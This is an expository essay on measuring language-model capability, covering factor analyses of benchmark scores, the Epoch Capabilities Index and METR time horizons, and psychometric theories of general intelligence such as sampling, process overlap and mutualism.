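The Kaiser rule keeps every component whose eigenvalue is above 1, because such a component accounts for more variance than a single test. But in any small sample, unrelated tests correlate slightly by chance, which can push an eigenvalue above 1.

Researchers use parallel analysis to find which components are larger than chance alone would be likely to produce. They generate many tables of random, unrelated scores, with as many models and tests as the real table, and calculate the eigenvalues of each. They keep a component of the real data only if its eigenvalue is larger than the corresponding random one in at least 95% of the tables. Krakauer uses a variant that shuffles each benchmark's real scores among the models. In Zhu's data, the first eigenvalue was 9.53, above its threshold of 1.79, and the second was 0.91, below its threshold of 1.57, so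 Zhu kept one factor.

This is weaker evidence against further factors than it looks. The twelve eigenvalues must add up to 12, so the first leaves only 2.47 for the other eleven. A second eigenvalue of 1.57 would take up almost two thirds of that remainder. The actual second eigenvalue, 0.91, is more than four times the 0.21 we would expect if all the benchmarks correlated equally. Another common criterion, which keeps a factor if it improves the fit enough to justify the added complexity, gives four factors in the same data.

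Published counts of factors differ so much partly because studies use different rules for deciding how many to keep. Zhu cites a study of 60 models and 44 benchmarks that found eight factors using the Kaiser rule and a target for total variance explained.

### The first studies of language models

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, credits Burnell and colleagues (2023) with the first factor analysis of language models' capabilities. Across the 29 models they studied, the average correlation between tasks was 0.56. They settled on three factors, which they called comprehension, reasoning and language modelling. Comprehension correlated at 0.51 with reasoning and 0.43 with language modelling, so the three were far from independent. Their factor model did not meet the usual standards of fit, which they attributed to the small sample.

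Ilić and Gignac had far more models, but many were slight variations on others. Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, had scores for 3,862 models on 8 March 2024. Ilić and Gignac removed near-duplicates with a clustering program, dropped models that had since disappeared from the site, and then dropped models of the same size with very similar names, which left 591. Looser rules left 1,599 or 2,415 models and gave much the same results.

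The study used twelve tests to represent four abilities from research on human intelligence: reasoning about new problems, knowledge of mathematics, reading and writing, and knowledge of particular subjects. The mean correlation between tests was 0.73, and a general factor accounted for 66% of the variance in scores. The four abilities did not separate as planned. The statistical model that fitted acceptably had the general factor and one smaller factor, which combined subject knowledge with reading and writing.

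Ilić and Gignac call this factor "artificial general ability" rather than intelligence, because they define artificial intelligence as a system's greatest capacity to complete *novel* tasks. A model may have met a benchmark's questions, or very similar ones, in training. Its score would then show what psychologists call achievement, like the exam result of a student who has revised thoroughly. For the same reason, Chollet distinguishes skill from the efficiency of acquiring it. Ilić and Gignac leave open whether the models mainly show achievement. Factor analysis could not settle this, because some well-prepared students can also score consistently higher than others across exams.

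They also note that in people a general factor appears at every level of ability, and they conclude that the term "artificial general intelligence" should refer to the positive manifold rather than to human-level ability. Oddly, three programs that score 1%, 2% and 3% on every test would then qualify, because they form a perfect positive manifold, though all three perform very badly. A general factor measures how similarly the tests rank a group of systems, not how capable any one of them is.

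### Adjusting for release date and size

Shoe size correlates with vocabulary among schoolchildren of all ages because both increase as children grow, but there is little reason to expect a correlation among ten-year-olds alone. Language models could similarly show a positive manifold, in which scores on all benchmarks correlate positively, because newer models are better at nearly everything.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that compiles benchmark results, found a median correlation of 0.73 between the rankings on different benchmarks, with 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for those in different categories. It cites this agreement in support of a single index of capability, but warns that the wide range of models in its data may raise the correlations. One of its benchmarks has scores for models from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, and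 almost any test would put those two in the same order.

The usual remedy is to predict each score from the release date and keep only the residual, which is how far the model lies above or below what we would expect for its date. We then correlate the residuals. If two tests correlate with each other at $r_{12}$ and with the date at $r_{1t}$ and $r_{2t}$, the adjusted correlation is

$$\frac{r_{12} - r_{1t}\,r_{2t}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{1t}^2)(1 - r_{2t}^2)}}.$$

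Two tests that correlate at 0.8 with each other and at 0.7 with the date have a correlation of 0.31/0.51, or about 0.61, after adjusting for the date. If both correlated at 0.9 with the date, a correlation of 0.81 between them would fall to zero.

Krakauer had complete scores on five benchmarks for 19 models. Adjusting for date weakened the correlations between benchmarks, but all ten pairs still correlated positively. The first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%.

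Zhu's data are more recent, and were collected under more uniform conditions because a single operator, Artificial Analysis, ran all the tests. Its leaderboard of 6 July 2026 listed 548 configurations, where a configuration is one model at one setting of reasoning effort. Only 96 of them had scores on all twelve benchmarks. Adjusting for release date lowered the first factor's share of common variance by 14.9 points, from 74.5% to 59.6%. The 95% interval for this fall runs from −5.3 to 32.7 points, so the data are compatible with no fall and with one twice as large. Zhu predicted a fall of at least 15 points before seeing the data, and reports that the prediction failed. Parallel analysis still kept exactly one factor after the adjustment.

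Kearns adjusted for model size instead of date. He suspected that the large general factors in earlier studies mostly reflected the number of parameters, the adjustable weights inside a network. He used scores from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking on Hugging Face, for 4,395 models on 19 tasks, including detecting sarcasm and naming the shape that a piece of drawing code produces. In his statistical model, size influences a handful of capabilities, which determine the scores apart from errors specific to each task. He reports that this statistical model fits better, for its complexity, than ordinary factor analysis, and that the dominant factor disappears.

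According to Zhu's account of the study, adjusting for size lowered the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48. If all 19 tasks were equally correlated, the first component's share of the variance would fall from 66% to 51%. After the adjustment, the tasks still correlated about as strongly as human cognitive tests do, but all 19 came from the same benchmark, which probably raised the average correlation.

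Whether to adjust for size and release date depends on the comparison being made. Kearns argues that size is a feature of a model's design and not a capability. But if adding parameters makes a model better at everything, size is one reason a single number can rank large and small models, and adjusting for it discards a real difference. Zhu grants the same about release date, since later models have better data and training. The unadjusted figures are right for comparing a model from 2023 with one from 2026, but someone choosing between models released around the same time should use the adjusted figures, which give less support to a single ranking.

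### Structure beyond the general factor

A factor too weak to pass parallel analysis can still help with prediction. Zhu tested this on the four benchmarks in the battery that imitate paid work or involve multi-step tool use. For each one, Zhu used four fifths of the configurations to fit a formula that predicted scores from the other eleven benchmarks, then checked the predictions on the remaining fifth. Formulas that used only a configuration's average score accounted for 77% of the variance, compared with 81% for formulas that used three factors.

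The gain is small but unlikely to be luck. With the variance of each benchmark set to 1, the average squared error fell by 0.037, with a 95% interval from 0.019 to 0.055. The three factors did better than the average with linear formulas, which fitted best overall, but worse with methods that build decision trees. The factors also helped at least as much with the other eight benchmarks, so the gain does not show that paid work requires a separate ability. A single number captures most, but not all, of the real differences between these systems.

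Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, analyzed how more than 4,000 language models answered individual questions from six benchmarks on the Open LLM Leaderboard. They compared six statistical models of how the answers are correlated. In the simplest, a single factor influences every answer. In another, each benchmark has its own factor, unrelated to the others. They preferred a third, the bifactor model, in which each answer depends on a general factor and on one specific to the benchmark.

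One test of the candidate statistical models was how well each predicted answers held back from the analysis, measured as the chance that it gave a correctly answered question a higher probability of success than a wrongly answered one. That chance was 0.95 for the bifactor model, 0.90 for the single-factor model and 0.95 for the model with separate factors. The separate-factor model was worse at reproducing the correlations between benchmarks, because it allows none.

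Benchmark-specific factors help show changes that a composite score hides. When developers tuned a model to follow instructions, its level on the factor specific to the instruction-following benchmark rose sharply, while its level on the general factor fell slightly. Its level on the factor specific to MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning about stories, also tended to fall, though that estimate was less stable. Hardy and colleagues suggest there may be a trade-off between the two skills. They also randomly assigned the questions to benchmarks and found that some of the more flexible statistical models still fitted well. A good fit alone is therefore poor evidence that a benchmark measures the ability it is named after.

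Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, found a general factor across 156 models and ten standard benchmarks. To find out what those benchmarks miss, they adapted three tests that psychologists use on people. In the first, the model completes a pattern in a grid of figures or symbols. In the second, it searches boxes for hidden tokens and should avoid boxes it already knows to be empty. In the third, it sorts cards by a rule that changes without warning, which it must work out from feedback.

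Scores on these tests correlated positively with scores on the standard benchmarks, but Haznitrama and colleagues conclude that the tests also measure something distinct. On the box search, GPT-5 scored 0.63 out of 1 from pictures alone and 0.99 when the pictures came with text that added nothing about the state of the game. People's scores on that test did not differ significantly between formats. On the pattern test, people did much better with pictures (81%) than with written symbols (43 to 44%), while the models did better with text. These results suggest that a test can rank models sensibly even if models and people find it hard for different reasons.

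Haznitrama and colleagues ran the new tests on only ten models, all from 2025, so how distinct the tests are is still uncertain. With ten models, a measured correlation of 0.6 is compatible with a true correlation between about zero and 0.9.

### Whether the general factor is weakening

Krakauer thinks that language models are becoming less alike in their strengths. He gathered published scores for 39 models from February 2019 to December 2025 and divided them into four periods. In each he analysed four benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, harder mathematics and programming:

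| Period | Models with all four scores | Mean correlation | First component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

His explanation is that every laboratory trained ever larger networks on ever more text in the second period, and that they later diverged. Some built models that reason at length before answering, and others specialised in code or relied on tools.

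The fall from 92% to 64% depends on the last period, which has only four models, too few for parallel analysis. Krakauer presents that part of the result as descriptive. When he added models one at a time in order of release and kept all the earlier ones, the first component on these four benchmarks never fell below 90%.

Krakauer does not rule out a simpler explanation. Models from the same few months may have similar overall ability, and benchmarks stop separating models that all score near the maximum. Suppose each score is the sum of general ability and independent noise with a variance of 1. If ability has a variance of 9, any two tests correlate at 0.9, and the first component of four tests accounts for 92.5% of the variance. If the models are closer together, so that ability has a variance of 1, the correlation is 0.5 and the first component accounts for 62.5%. These percentages are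 almost exactly Krakauer's highest and lowest figures, even though no model in this example has specialised.

To follow the change more closely, Krakauer uses the effective dimensionality,

$$d_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_k \lambda_k\right)^2}{\sum_k \lambda_k^2},$$

where the $\lambda_k$ are the eigenvalues. If one component takes everything, the result is 1. If all the components are equal, it is the number of tests. For twelve tests that all correlate at 0.79, the sum of the eigenvalues is 12 and the sum of their squares is about 94.4, which gives 144/94.4, or about 1.5 dimensions.

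On five benchmarks, the effective dimensionality rose from 1.19 in the second period to 1.62 in the third, with seven models in each. Five tests that correlate at 0.47, as human tests roughly do, would have an effective dimensionality of about 2.7. Even if the rise is genuine, the models' scores were unusually closely correlated in the second period and were still more closely correlated than people's in the third.

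After removing the first component, Krakauer also found negative correlations in seven of the ten pairs of benchmarks, and an average correlation of −0.24 across all ten. He infers that models gain one ability at the expense of another, but arithmetic alone would produce this average. The five benchmarks have nearly equal weights in the first component, so removing it is almost the same as subtracting each model's average from its scores. The remainders must then add up to roughly zero for every model, and five equally variable quantities that always add up to zero have an average correlation of −0.25.

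Scores on competition mathematics and graduate-level science still correlated at 0.59, and scores on school arithmetic and programming at 0.53. This suggests two clusters of skills beneath the general factor, though the sample was only 19 models.

### The choice of models and tests

Psychologists can sample a human population that exists independently of their research, but language models have no such population. Companies may release only the models that do well in their own trials, and public leaderboards contain many modified copies of a few originals. Decisions about which entries to keep and how to correlate them can change the result substantially. In Zhu's analysis, keeping one entry per model raised the first factor's share of common variance from 74.5% to 90.2%. Correlating ranks instead of scores raised it to 94.5%.

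The choice of tests matters just as much. Zhu left out the only benchmark with images because too few models had scores on it. If twelve tests correlate with one another at 0.79 and a thirteenth correlates with none of them, the first eigenvalue is still 9.69, and its share of the variance is 9.69/13, or 75%. A general factor that large would normally count as strong, yet it would not predict performance on the thirteenth test at all. Counting the objects in a crowded picture might be an ability unrelated to the others in this way, and a set of tests without such a task could not reveal it.

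Even within a fixed set of benchmarks, a strong general factor does not determine which model ranks first. Hardy and colleagues compared the leaderboard's ranking with a ranking by their estimates of the general factor, which allowed for differences in size, tuning and origin. The two rankings correlated at 0.86 and agreed on about 83% of pairs of models, but only one model in the leaderboard's top 1% was also in the top 1% on the general factor. This may be partly because gains specific to one benchmark also raise a model's leaderboard average. Near the top, where scores are close, tuning a model to follow instructions could move it above many others without making it better at anything else.

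## Indices that place models, tests and people on one scale

Factor analysis works best with a complete table of scores, but most models have been tested on only a few of the available benchmarks. Zhu had to leave out most of the leaderboard's configurations for this reason. Item response models can handle missing scores. They predict a score from the test-taker's ability and the test's difficulty, both measured on the same scale, so researchers can use them to compare two models that never took the same test.

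### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The best-known scale of this kind for language models is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 41 benchmarks according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Its method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They predict the score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ as

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

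$C_m$ is the model's capability and $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty. The function $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a proportion between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope $\alpha_b$ determines how quickly scores rise around that point. It is steeper when the benchmark's tasks are more similar in difficulty.

Ho and colleagues estimate a capability of 1.60 for GPT-4 and 2.65 for GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting. For an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3, the formula gives $\sigma(3 \times -0.40) = \sigma(-1.2)$, or 23%, for GPT-4 and $\sigma(3 \times 0.65) = \sigma(1.95)$, or 88%, for GPT-5.

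In practice, the method calculates capabilities from scores. Suppose an easy test and a hard test both have a slope of 1, so a model scores 50% when its capability equals the test's difficulty and 88% when it is 2 units higher. Model A scores 50% on the easy test, B scores 88% on the easy test and 50% on the hard one, and C scores 88% on the hard test. B is therefore 2 units above A, and C is 2 units above B, which places C 4 units above A even though A and C took no test in common. The method also predicts that C would score 98% on the easy test and A 12% on the hard one, which anyone can check by giving them those tests.

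With real data the slopes are unknown too, so a program adjusts every capability, difficulty and slope together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the actual ones. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, covering about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the predictions accounted for an average of 81% of the variance in scores.

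The errors differ by company. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse than predicted on SWE-bench Verified. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that the companies optimise for different things, and they cite a second component that their colleague Greg Burnham found in nearly the same data. They write that it is "of course not the case" that one number can capture a model's capabilities, but they assumed so because it was the simplest thing to try.

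The index also doesn't solve the problem of weights. If someone split a benchmark into two similar halves and entered them separately, the benchmark would count about twice as much, although the questions and answers would be the same.

### The zero and the unit

Scores alone do not determine the scale's zero or the size of its unit. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty leaves the differences between them unchanged, so the predictions stay the same. They also stay the same if we double every capability and difficulty and halve every slope. Ho and colleagues therefore fixed the scale by convention, giving WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. For the published index, Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, according to its *FAQ*.

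This makes it meaningless to call one model twice as capable as another. GPT-5's score is 66% higher than GPT-4's on the scale in the paper but 19% higher on the published scale, and we can't learn anything about the models from either percentage.

As on any interval scale, changing the convention does not affect comparisons between gaps. OpenAI's o1-mini, at 2.16 in the paper, lies 53% of the way from GPT-4 to GPT-5 under every convention. A claim that progress is linear, meaning that capability rises by equal amounts in equal times, also compares gaps, so it does not depend on the convention, but it does depend on the S-shaped curve that converts differences in score into differences in capability.

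### Recent values

Epoch AI publishes the index with 90% intervals. These are some of the values from a table that covers models released up to August 2026:

| Model | Released | Index | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | set by convention |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 155.0 | 153.3 to 156.6 |
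| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0 to 164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 161.1 | 158.7 to 164.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 161.6 | 158.9 to 164.7 |

The highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models that reason at length before answering. At that rate, the 1.4 points between Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol amount to about five weeks of progress. The intervals of the last four models overlap almost completely, so the table provides little evidence for ranking them.

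The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the top model on the index has changed 17 times since February 2024, and that the median leader stayed there about seven weeks. Some of those changes were tiny. GPT-5 Pro passed GPT-5 by 0.3 points, but the uncertainty interval around its own score is more than 3 points wide, so that lead may not reflect a real difference.

### Time horizon as a scale

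METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures capability in a unit that everyone knows. It records how long people take to do various tasks, mostly in software, and then finds the length of task that a given model completes half the time. This length is the model's time horizon. In outline, the chance that a model with horizon $h$ succeeds at a task that takes people a time $t$ is

$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(\alpha(\log h - \log t)\big).$$

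This is another item response model, with $\log h$ as capability and $\log t$ as difficulty. METR can measure difficulty by timing people, while Epoch AI has to infer it from the models' scores.

The two scales agree well. Ho and colleagues used about 60% of the models that METR had measured to find a formula linking the index to the logarithm of the time horizon, then checked it on the rest. The R², or share of variance accounted for, was 0.85. For the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data to try the same thing, the median was 0.62. The formula is

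$$h = \exp(3.69\,C - 4.58),$$

with $h$ in minutes. It gives GPT-4 a horizon of about 4 minutes and GPT-5 about 3 hours.

Because $C$ is in the exponent, adding a fixed amount to capability multiplies the horizon by a fixed factor. In the paper's data, the best models gained about 0.55 units a year, which multiplies the horizon by 7.6 each year. The same progress is therefore a straight line on a graph of the index and a curve that gets steeper on a graph of time horizons.

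### The dispute over the vertical axis

People draw large conclusions from the shape of these graphs. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark presented the index in a talk as a graph meant to represent all of AI progress. Epoch AI warns that the things we care about may not rise in proportion to the index. But it holds that the scale itself is linear, so a gain of 10 points should in theory be as impressive from 140 as from 100.

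The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that nobody has justified this claim, because the equal intervals come from the choice of curve. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, the S-shaped curve makes a rise from 50% to 75% worth 1.10 units and a rise from 75% to 95% worth 1.85, so the second rise is bigger. With a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, the first would be bigger, at 25 points against 20. The essay notes that Ho and colleagues tried both curves and that the two fit the data about equally well, with R² values of 0.864 and 0.868.

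This is a small problem by itself, since according to the essay another reasonable curve would change individual gaps but not the broad picture. A larger problem, in the essay's view, is that the tests change along with the models. Researchers design benchmarks to separate current models, and since 2024 many new ones have tested mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, the strengths of the new reasoning models. Suppose models improve by 2 units a year at reasoning and not at all at anything else. If reasoning makes up half of an index, the index rises by 1 unit a year. If new benchmarks raise that share to 90%, the index rises by 1.8 units a year, although the models are improving no faster than before.

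This bears on Ho and colleagues' finding that the best models' progress sped up in about April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. The essay reports that benchmarks released since the start of 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as older ones. A shift towards the strengths of newer models might produce this difference, but it would also fit a real acceleration that the method measured correctly, and the essay calls its own evidence far from conclusive. When Ho and colleagues ran their detection method on simulated data with no acceleration, it still reported one 38% of the time on average.

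METR's time horizons also show faster growth from 2024, but this may not be independent confirmation. METR combined a set of very short tasks with a set of longer ones, and according to the essay, the speed-up begins roughly where models move from the first set to the second.

Time has a true zero and a fixed unit, so ratios between time horizons are meaningful, unlike ratios between index scores. But a model with twice the time horizon isn't necessarily twice as capable. Claude Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 293 minutes. Opus 4.6, released ten weeks later, has a horizon of 719 minutes and scores 5 points higher on the index. If capability were proportional to time horizon, the gain between these two versions would be larger than all the progress in AI up to Opus 4.5.

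The essay's explanation is that the time people need multiplies as tasks get harder. A hard exam question might take a doctoral student an hour and an amateur several weeks, but we wouldn't say the student was hundreds of times better at mathematics. A task's length also depends on who does it. METR found that its own engineers completed tasks from maintaining its code about ten times as fast as the people it hired to establish task times. If a horizon multiplies every few months, that may be partly because of how human working time depends on difficulty.

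We can't use the scores to choose between the two graphs, because a fixed formula turns one into the other. The question "Is AI capability growing exponentially?" has no answer until someone specifies the quantity, as with the graph of an intelligence explosion. The essay recommends arguing about specific things instead, such as unemployment or security breaches.

### Adding people to the scale

A scale that includes both models and tests can in principle include people too, as test-takers whose capabilities are estimated from their scores. But different tasks are hard for people and for models. On ARC-AGI, a benchmark of abstract visual puzzles, average people score 77% and science and engineering graduates 98%. On the hardest part of GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, highly educated people from other fields score 22%, slightly worse than guessing. Many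 models do well on GPQA and badly on ARC-AGI.

A single index cannot represent a case where a person beats a model on ARC-AGI and the model beats the person on GPQA. The predicted score rises with capability on every benchmark, so the first result requires the person to have the higher capability and the second requires the model to have it, whatever the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes. Leaving out the benchmarks that people find easy makes it possible to put people on a single index, but then the choice of benchmarks has largely decided how they compare with the models.

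In September 2026 a group of researchers published an extension of the index that replaces the one capability with four. They fitted nine groups of people along with the models, from average adults to committees of experts. Each test-taker has four abilities $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_4$, and the predicted score is, in outline,

$$g + (1-g)\,\sigma\left(\sum_{k=1}^{4} a_k\theta_k - d\right),$$

where $g$ is the score from guessing, $d$ is the difficulty of the benchmark, and each $a_k$ says how much the benchmark depends on ability $k$. The abilities have no names until someone looks at which benchmarks depend on them. The researchers called them fluid intelligence (mainly ARC-AGI and similar puzzles), scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities (long practical tasks) and legacy question-answering (older tests).

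Whether people or the best models rank higher now depends on the ability tested. On scientific knowledge and reasoning, the best models score above all nine groups of people, though the researchers think this mostly reflects the models' recall. Even specialists with doctorates score only 43% on one of the chemistry tests. On fluid intelligence, the best models have probably passed average people but not experts. On agentic capabilities, they were reaching the level of skilled generalists at about the time of publication. People lead on the older question-answering tests, but none of the leading models has been tested on them, so this lead is little evidence of how people compare with those models.

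To compare the two versions, the researchers estimated how well each would predict scores not used to fit it, by adding up the logarithms of the probability densities it gave to the actual scores. The total for the four-ability version was higher by about 1,000, roughly 30 times the standard error. A three-ability version did worse than the four-ability one. But the comparison includes the people and the puzzles they find easy, where a single index is bound to fail, so it does not show how much four abilities would improve on one for the models alone.

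The data are also sparse, with scores in only 6% of the table of test-takers and benchmarks, or about six for each test-taker. Using these scores alone, repeated runs of the program arrived at two different sets of four abilities. The researchers had to add two assumptions before all the runs agreed. The first is that experts are at least as good as skilled generalists at everything, and that a committee is at least as good as its members. The second is that each new model in a family improves on the last, though strong enough data can override this.

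Even then, four of the ten runs placed the groups of people differently from the other six, most of all on agentic capabilities, and both versions fit the scores equally well. The best models have passed average people on fluid intelligence in the six runs but not in the four. The positions of the leading models hardly change, so the uncertainty is in the comparison with people that the extension was meant to provide.

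Better data would help, but a group such as "top performers" would still be an odd test-taker. Its scores come from the best human rater on a set of reasoning tasks and the best player on GeoBench, and there is no reason to think that one person could match both.

### Rating tasks by what they demand

The four abilities were inferred from the scores, so a different collection of models or tests might have produced different ones. The ADeLe Team raises this objection to both item response models and factor analysis. If all models of a generation have an ability, or all lack it, it causes no differences between their scores, so these methods will not detect it. Human abilities are stable enough over decades for such methods to work, but the population of models changes every few months. Epoch AI acknowledges that a model's index can shift when new models and results are added, even without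 new tests of that model.

ADeLe starts from the tasks instead. Lexin Zhou and colleagues (2026) defined 18 scales, including reasoning, attention, comprehension and knowledge of various sciences, before looking at any scores. For each scale, experts wrote a guide to rating how much of the ability a question requires, and the team used it to rate individual questions. They then looked at how often a model succeeded at each level of demand. A model that answers nearly everything up to level 3 in quantitative reasoning and little above it has a clear limit on that scale, and its limits on all 18 scales make up its profile.

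The profile can predict whether a model will get a particular question right. Epoch AI's index cannot, because it assigns one difficulty to a whole benchmark. An item response model fitted to individual questions can, but it needs other models' answers to a question to estimate how hard it is. ADeLe needs only the question's ratings, so it can make predictions about a question that no model has tried. It can also predict that one model will do better on a question that demands a lot of chemistry and another on a question that demands a lot of logic, whereas any single scale predicts that the same model will do better on both.

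The team tested these predictions on 15 models. The predictions scored between 0.73 and 0.85 on unfamiliar kinds of task, depending on the model. This is the same measure that Hardy and colleagues used for held-back answers, and guessing would score 0.5. Hardy and colleagues got 0.90 from a single factor, but their task was much easier because they were predicting missing answers to questions that other models had already attempted.

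These are the team's own results, and all 15 models are old, with OpenAI's o1 among the strongest. Someone also still has to choose which abilities to list in advance, and others have proposed different lists. The team says the initial list matters little as long as someone checks how well it predicts. That seems right to me for prediction, but it means that good predictions can't show that there are really 18 abilities rather than 12 or 30.

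### What one number can be used for

A single index is most useful for tracking a trend over several years. GPT-4 and Claude Fable 5 are 36 points apart, far more than the uncertainty in either score, and no one benchmark could have measured both well. The trend also has some predictive value. When Ho and colleagues extended the trend from before September 2024 by a year, the forecast was only slightly too low, even though reasoning models appeared just after the cut-off.

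It is also reasonable to use the index to roughly rank models of similar design. A lead of 10 points, unlike a lead of 1, is good evidence that a model will do better on most tests of the kind in the index. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model can score low and still excel in its own field, so tests of a particular job are a better guide to choosing a model for it.

The index does not show whether a model is more intelligent than a person. The two can rank in opposite orders on ARC-AGI and GPQA, so a single number that puts one first must ignore one of the results or give it less weight. Models resemble each other enough for one scale to predict most of their scores, but the scores alone do not show what causes this resemblance or whether training could make the models' abilities less correlated.

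## Why scores correlate, and experiments that change one ability at a time

Spearman thought that people's test scores correlate because each person has a certain amount of mental energy, which every test draws on. Later psychologists proposed more concrete candidates for *g*, such as the brain's processing speed, its size, or the capacity of working memory. Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017) write in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* that a century of research has produced no agreement on where *g* comes from.

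They compare two ways to interpret a factor. Suppose we take readings from several cheap thermometers in many places. The readings correlate, factor analysis finds one factor, and that factor is temperature, which causes all the readings. An economic index also summarises many figures that rise and fall together, but it doesn't cause them. If the general factor is like temperature, a scale of intelligence has a single quantity to measure. If it is like an economic index, something else must explain why the scores correlate.

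### Overlapping samples of small abilities

In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that tests can correlate without any general ability. He imagined that the mind has many small, independent elements, which he called bonds, and that each test uses a sample of them.

Suppose there are 100 elements, and people's levels on each one vary independently with a variance of 1. Two tests each use a random 50 elements, and a person's score on a test is the sum of their levels on its elements. On average, half of the first test's elements also belong to the second, so the tests share 25. Each score has a variance of 50. The covariance, which measures how far the two scores vary together, equals the number of shared elements. The correlation is therefore about

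$$r = \frac{25}{\sqrt{50 \times 50}} = 0.5.$$

If each test uses a random share $p$ of the elements, the expected correlation between two tests is $p$. Tests that correlate as strongly as human cognitive tests would each use a little under half of the elements, and Zhu's twelve benchmarks would each use about four fifths.

A single ability with a loading of 0.71 on every test would produce the same correlation, because 0.71 × 0.71 is also about 0.5. *Measuring mental capacity* compares a modern version of Thomson's model with Spearman's and calls the two "statistically indistinguishable", even though they describe the brain very differently. According to *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010), a sampling model can match a factor model's correlations as closely as we like.

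In *A Gaggle of g's*, Tredoux (2025) argues that Thomson merely restated Spearman's ideas from a different starting point. This is partly right, since the sum of a person's 100 elements in the example correlates with every test at 0.71 and so behaves like a general factor. But the two accounts make different predictions, because raising Spearman's general ability improves performance on every test, while raising one of Thomson's elements improves it only on the tests that use that element.

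Critics of Thomson's theory say that brain damage sometimes causes very specific impairments, whereas they would expect the loss of shared elements to affect many tests. They also say that some apparently unrelated tests correlate highly, while scores for repeating digits forwards and backwards correlate only modestly. Van der Maas and colleagues doubt that these findings are robust. A more basic problem is that Thomson never said what the elements were.

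Process overlap theory, which Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway proposed in 2016, tries to fill this gap. As Conway, Kovacs and colleagues (2021), in *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, explain it, a test question requires several kinds of mental process. Some are specific, such as verbal or spatial processes, and others control attention and are useful for many kinds of question. No single process is necessary for every question. The chance of a correct answer is, in outline,

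$$P(\text{correct}) = \prod_{l} \sigma\Big(\sum_{m} a_l(\theta_{lm} - b_l)\Big),$$

where $\theta_{lm}$ is the person's level on process $m$ of kind $l$, $a_l$ and $b_l$ describe what the question demands of that kind, and $\sigma$ is the S-shaped curve from item response models. Levels add up within a kind, so one strong spatial process can make up for a weak one. The results for different kinds are multiplied, so spatial skill cannot make up for poor attention. If a person has a 0.5 chance of meeting a question's demands on attention and a 0.9 chance of meeting its spatial demands, the chance of a correct answer is 0.45. Perfect spatial skill would raise it only to 0.5. Weak attention therefore holds a person back on many different tests, and those tests correlate.

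### Abilities that help each other grow

*A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, 2006) proposes that abilities start out unrelated and become correlated as they develop. It compares the mind to a lake. If we measured water quality and the number and variety of plants and animals in many lakes, the measurements might all correlate positively. Ecologists could explain this by the way the parts of a lake support each other, without supposing that each lake has some amount of general quality.

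The theory is called mutualism, and its equation comes from models of animal populations. An ability $x_i$ grows according to

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = a_i x_i\left(1 - \frac{x_i}{K_i}\right) + a_i \sum_{j \neq i} \frac{M_{ij}\, x_i x_j}{K_i}.$$

The first term describes growth that starts slowly, speeds up and levels off at a limit $K_i$, which depends on a person's genes and environment. The second term adds the help that ability $i$ gets from the others, where $M_{ij}$ is how strongly ability $j$ helps it. For example, a larger vocabulary might make it easier to learn to reason, and better reasoning might make it easier to work out what new words mean.

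Growth stops when each ability equals its own limit plus the help from the others. With two abilities and help of strength $c$ in both directions, this means that $x_1 = K_1 + c\,x_2$ and $x_2 = K_2 + c\,x_1$, so

$$x_1 = \frac{K_1 + c K_2}{1 - c^2}, \qquad x_2 = \frac{K_2 + c K_1}{1 - c^2}.$$

If $c$ is 0.25 and both limits are 10, both abilities reach 13.3. If a person's second limit is 14 instead, their second ability reaches 17.6 and their first reaches 14.4. If the two limits vary independently and equally across people, the abilities correlate at $2c/(1+c^2)$, or 0.47, about the average for human tests. Van der Maas and colleagues prove that when every ability helps every other equally, the correlations are exactly those that a single factor with equal loadings would produce.

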